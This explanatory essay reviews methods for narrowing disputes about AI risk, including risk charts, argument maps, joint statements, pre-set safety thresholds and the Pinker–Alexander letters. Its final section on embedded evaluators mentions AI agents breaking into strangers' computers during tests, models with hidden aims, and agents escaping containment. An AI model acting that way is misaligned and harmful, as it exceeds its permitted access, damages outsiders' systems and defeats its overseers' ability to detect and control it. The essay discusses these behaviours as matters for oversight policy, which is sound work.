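| Fix thresholds in advance | People decide what a result means after seeing it | A few cases, including one in which a company weakened its own rule |
| Exchange letters | Opponents misquote and interrupt each other | One long exchange, with mixed results |

### Separating the risk from its politics

Sætra and Danaher list five objections that critics made to the 2023 warnings about extinction: the risk is speculative, talking about it diverts attention from present harms, companies use such talk to avoid regulation, precautions would deprive people of the benefits of AI, and the warnings feed hype. Only the first concerns how likely extinction is. The objection about lost benefits concerns the downside of a response. The other three concern the effects of talking about extinction or the motives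 for doing so, so disproving the charge of hype, for example, would not show how likely extinction is.

Sætra and Danaher take their remedy from corporate risk management. For each risk, people ask how large the event would be, how badly it would affect them, how likely it is to reach that size, and how much better they could control it. They then plot all the risks on one chart of likelihood against impact. In the illustration, runaway AI is unlikely but would have a very high impact, while discrimination by AI systems is extremely likely but has a lower impact. Sætra and Danaher stress that a proper analysis might place either risk elsewhere.

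The chart helps because nobody has to choose a single risk to worry about. Sætra and Danaher imagine a chemicals company where one executive raises the danger of spills and another doubts that a carbon-heavy business can survive long term. Competent managers would plan for both, without accusing either executive of distracting from the other problem.

However, a chart like this is too coarse to settle whether to hold a review. Two people might both call a danger "unlikely" even though one means 0.1% and the other means 5%. In the invented example, the first person should release the system and the second should review it.

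The method also requires people to accept that they can discuss a risk apart from its politics. Some reject this because they think choosing which risks to measure is already political. Sætra and Danaher doubt that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru or Émile Torres would fill in a chart with people whose ideology they consider dangerous. Sætra and Danaher expect at most a truce between these groups over particular rules. They did not test the method on anyone.

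### Keeping people out of camps

Bristow and colleagues worry about ideological sorting, which pushes opinions into mutually exclusive groups. Political scientists regard it as a risk factor for destructive conflict, partly because it leaves few people who can explain one side to the other. Bristow and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Build institutions with room for several concerns, such as a government with separate teams for separate harms.
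- Bring people from different fields into joint projects, such as an open letter asking for legal protection for independent evaluators.
- Test disputed claims wherever possible.
- Be a "surprising validator", someone who says publicly when the other side is right or their own side is wrong.
- Where appropriate, give the public a say through democratic processes.

The sources give examples of each piece of advice but no evidence that following any of it reduced hostility. Testing claims has achieved the most. For example, Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines weakened the claim that talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms, but they couldn't show how such talk affects funding or legislation.

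Researchers could easily test the recommendation about surprising validators by attributing the same proposal to an ally for some participants and to an opponent for others. Nathan Lambert acted as a surprising validator in September 2026, when he defended Jacob Coxon's good faith while rejecting his view of extinction. Nobody knows whether this made any of Lambert's readers more willing to listen to Coxon.

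Speaking against one's own side can be risky. Bristow and colleagues found the subject so sensitive that they didn't name the people who had commented on their draft, and they withheld some references to protect individuals. They also report that some ethics researchers want safety advocates to acknowledge that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. This would be a small concession, since advocates wouldn't have to change their forecasts to make it.

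### Mapping where arguments part

Sceptics sometimes complain that they have no clear argument to answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, write that "there is no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unifies the AI safety community. An argument map could supply a standard argument by breaking the case into separate claims and showing which depend on which.

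In *Why They Disagree*, Özgecan Koçak and two colleagues mapped what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, had said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. Language models did most of the work:

1. Two models separately summarised each guest's views on AI's risks and effects, and a third checked their summaries against the transcript and wrote a final version.
2. The models broke each summary into conclusions and premises, including premises that the guest had left unsaid. They labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement.
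3. They paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones by other guests on the same topic and asked whether one person could hold both.
4. Where nobody could, they looked for the premises that clashed. They called a clash a root disagreement if it would remain after the guests had settled the others.

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, never debated each other on the podcast. LeCun thinks that people can manage catastrophic risks as AI gradually develops, and Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The models found three root disagreements between them:

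- whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether a large number of good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable
- whether past success with countermeasures says anything about a failure that leaves no second chance

Four further clashes would disappear if they settled the one about speed.

The map also shows how much an objection would achieve. LeCun gives three separate arguments for his conclusion, so a critic who refutes one still has to answer the other two. Yampolskiy's premises form a single argument, so a critic needs to refute only one essential premise.

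The models compared thousands of pairs of arguments about existential risk as a whole. The table shows how often each kind of premise appeared and how often it was the root of a disagreement. Definitions account for the rest.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
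| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests therefore disagreed about the facts much less than their frequent citations would suggest. They disagreed mostly about causes and about what will happen. Disputes about jobs followed a similar pattern, and almost half of the root disagreements in them were about forecasts. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in disputes about AI companions, but the sample was too small to be sure.

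This is encouraging, since evidence can change a forecast more easily than it can change a value. But a dispute about a review probably involves values more than a dispute about extinction does. LeCun and Yampolskiy both think extinction is unacceptable, and their values might conflict only over what to give up to avoid it. Koçak and colleagues found such a conflict when they compared Sam Altman with the investor Ray Dalio. Both expected AI to eliminate jobs, yet two of their four root disagreements were about values, including whether a change that helps people on average calls for urgent action for those it hurts.

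Two doctoral students checked the maps for 30 of the summaries. With the November 2025 version, at least one of them was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. With the June 2026 version, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. This is good evidence that the arguments were extracted accurately, but the main finding also depends on the later step, in which models decide where two arguments clash. Speakers left 42.5% of the value judgements unsaid, so the low figure for disputes about values depends on how well the models guessed those judgements.

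Koçak and colleagues offer the maps to onlookers and don't expect the maps to reconcile the speakers. No one has yet tested whether studying a map helps an onlooker reach a better judgement about AI.

### Statements that opponents write together

Opponents can also do some of this mapping themselves by writing down what they agree on. Two groups did this in *Asterisk* magazine in November 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*. All five agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that transparency, audits and reporting are worthwhile. They also wanted governments to watch for companies secretly using AI to speed up their own research.

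The two sides' most useful agreement was that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a system with something close to the full range of human abilities, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether and when one will arrive, and they can support the same audits before they know the answer.

The joint statement didn't settle their disagreement over stronger measures. In 2026 Lifland wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible, while Narayanan and Kapoor warned against turning to emergency powers before governments had tried ordinary ones. Nobody measured whether the statement affected its readers. People who agree to write with their opponents may be easier to reconcile than most.

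Careful wording can also make agreement look wider than it is. Zvi counted 1,224 signatories to the July 2026 letter from AI company employees a day after its release, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. But this support is evidence of agreement only on what the letter specifies, which doesn't include when anyone should use the tools the signatories request.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

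A company can set a threshold for action before it runs a test, when nobody knows whom the result will favour. In a typical safety framework, a company describes a dangerous ability, chooses tests for it, and lists the safeguards it must have before it develops or releases a model with that ability. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for the company to explain away an inconvenient result and for critics to demand a new test each time a model passes.

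OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best example so far, but one case can't show that companies with thresholds make better decisions than companies without them.

The obvious objection is that whoever writes a threshold can rewrite it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

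A reasonable argument for the change is that one company's pause may increase the danger if a less careful rival catches up in the meantime. But rivals are most likely to skip safety work when they are close together, so the new rule releases Anthropic from its pledge when the pledge would matter most. Competition was also foreseeable, so Anthropic could have included an exception for it from the start, and people would have known how far they could rely on the pledge.

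It helps to distinguish changing a test from changing what a company does after a bad result. A company that replaces a poor test with a better one may be making its threshold stricter or more accurate. Anthropic changed its response to a bad result, which is much harder to defend as a scientific improvement.

A threshold that might change can still be worth having. In the invented example with a 1% chance of danger, releasing the system without a review has an expected cost of 10. A review costs 6.14 if the developer always obeys the result, and 12 if it never does. If *r* is the chance that the developer rewrites its rule after a system fails, the expected cost is

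6.14 + 5.86*r*,

which stays below 10 as long as *r* is less than about 66%. However, this assumes that the developer is equally likely to rewrite the rule for every system. It has the strongest reason to do so for its most valuable model, which may also be the most dangerous one.

Companies could make it less tempting to rewrite their rules by promising not to change a threshold between the start of a test and the decision that follows, and by publishing what the old rule would have required whenever they adopt a new one. A law could go further and give someone outside the company the power to approve changes. Nobody has compared these safeguards either. But a written rule already gives critics a text to compare with later versions, which is how they could show that Anthropic had weakened its pledge.

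### What the Pinker–Alexander letters repaired

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander had argued about AI before 2026. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson describes 2022 emails among six people about GPT-3, an early language model. Pinker and three others were more impressed by its blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined and wrote *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) instead. Alexander replied with his own open letter. Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

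Writing made it easier to hold people to what they had said. Alexander quotes Pinker's argument before answering it, then recalls what Pinker said about earlier models. In 2022, AI models couldn't reliably work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two others. Alexander correctly predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, while Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that Pinker has admitted underestimating language models, and that he also hadn't expected companies to release products so recklessly.

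The letters also brought out some agreement about policy. According to IT之家, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a mock verdict in the novelist's voice, finds that both men think AI is dangerous and want it regulated but not banned. They are therefore closer to each other on this point than to Bernie Sanders, who was drafting a bill with 20-year prison sentences for work on superintelligence, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. But they still differ greatly on regulation, since Alexander also wants an international agreement to slow AI down.

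The exchange did less to settle the dispute about intelligence. Pinker objects that intelligence isn't a single quantity. Alexander replies with research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one general factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. He also cites a joke paper which "proves" that no machine can be bigger than a person because size has several dimensions. A cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person, and one system can likewise be plainly more intelligent than another. This answers Pinker's objection well, but benchmark scores can't show how far a very intelligent system could get without slow experiments, which matters more to how fast AI could become dangerous.

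The letters also did not establish a shared meaning for the numbers, which Pinker calls "moods with decimal points". IT之家 gives Alexander's estimate of the probability of extinction as 20% in June, while Robbins gives it as 25 to 30% in November. Readers of the two accounts can't tell whether he changed his mind or was answering a different question.

Exchanging letters didn't remove the hostility either. Alexander calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and jokes that he proposed a debate only because duels are illegal. He says he answers the arguments out of obligation. The format lets each man choose which points to pursue and how long to continue, and neither has to say what would change his mind. Robbins counted fifty pages in Pinker's November reply.

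### Five questions about embedded evaluators

In a shorter exchange, both sides could answer the same five questions about a particular proposal: which harm it concerns, what people will measure, which result leads to which action, what burdens it imposes and on whom, and who decides when it ends. These questions are also untested, but they make it hard to argue about doom in general.

Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies is a good proposal to try them on. The answers below combine arguments people in each group have made with guesses about points they have left open.

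| Question | Supporter of slowing down | Sceptic about catastrophe | Critic concerned with present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harm? | People lose control of a model that helps build its successors | Agents damage other people's systems | Products and agents hurt people outside the company |
| What do evaluators measure? | Hidden aims, behaviour without safeguards, and how much research AI does | Confirmed incidents, and false alarms on harmless systems | Intrusions, complaints and errors that affect some groups more than others |
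| Which result leads to which action? | A serious failure stops further training until the company fixes the cause | A confirmed incident leads to a repair and a public report | A harmful product comes off the market and the victims get compensation |
| What does it cost, and whom? | Weeks of delay, which all leading companies should share | Delay for users, so there should be a limit on it | The company pays, but doesn't choose its examiners |
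| Who decides when it ends? | The evaluators and a public authority, once control methods are reliable | Nobody needs to, because it expires unless new evidence justifies renewal | A public body that includes affected people, and not while the product is in use |

The three come closest to agreeing about harm. All of them can object to an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer, because agents have already done this. They differ when the supporter also counts a future loss of control as a harm and the critic also counts biased products. An evaluator with access only to training runs would miss most of what the critic cares about.

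Supporters and sceptics of a review can also share some measurements, such as logs of what agents did, but others would help only one side. In November 2026, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that OpenAI had published its models' perplexity after pretraining and proposed this as a way to measure the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 10, the model is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A steady fall might help a supporter judge how fast models are improving, but it wouldn't satisfy a sceptic who wants evidence of danger, since a model can predict text well and do no harm. Perplexity also doesn't measure who gets hurt, and a figure taken after pretraining misses any ability the model gains later in training.

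The supporter, the sceptic and the critic disagree most about what should happen after a bad result. Suppose the evaluators find that an agent entered another company's server during a test. The supporter wants to stop training more capable models, because the next agent may be harder to contain. The sceptic wants to repair the test environment and carry on. The critic wants to know what happened to the company that owned the server. All three can accept the finding and still disagree, so more measurement alone won't settle the disagreement.

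The action also largely determines the cost. Twenty evaluators paid $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year. If a new model would earn a company $5 billion a year, each week of delay costs about $96 million, nearly ten times the evaluators' annual pay. A sceptic who objects to the price is therefore mainly objecting to the delay, and might accept evaluators who could publish findings but not stop anything. Outside money could cover the evaluators' pay. In October 2026, Zvi mentioned a prize of $5 million to $20 million from SFF, a funder of AI safety work, for helping laboratories inspect each other. Given the source of the money, a sceptic might reasonably ask for a say in choosing the inspectors.

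The rule for ending the scheme determines who has to produce evidence. The burden is on the company if the scheme continues until someone shows that AI is safe, and on those who want to renew it if it expires after a year. A supporter could offer a test that the company can pass, with restrictions ending once examiners find at least nine of ten deliberately planted aims in each of three successive models. Examiners who catch 95% of such aims would have about a 76% chance of passing, compared with about 5% for those who catch 80%. The sceptic would then know which result ends the restrictions, although the supporter would have to accept that planted aims may be easier to find than accidental ones.

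If the three can't agree on the whole scheme, they could start with a rule that when logs show an agent has entered an outsider's computer without permission, the company stops that run, tells the computer's owner within three days and publishes an account of what happened. The critic gets help for the victim, the sceptic gets a narrow condition for stopping a run, and the supporter gets a record of how often agents escape. They would still disagree about whether to stop the company's other training runs, because the supporter's case for doing so depends on what future models will do, which evaluators can't observe in today's models.
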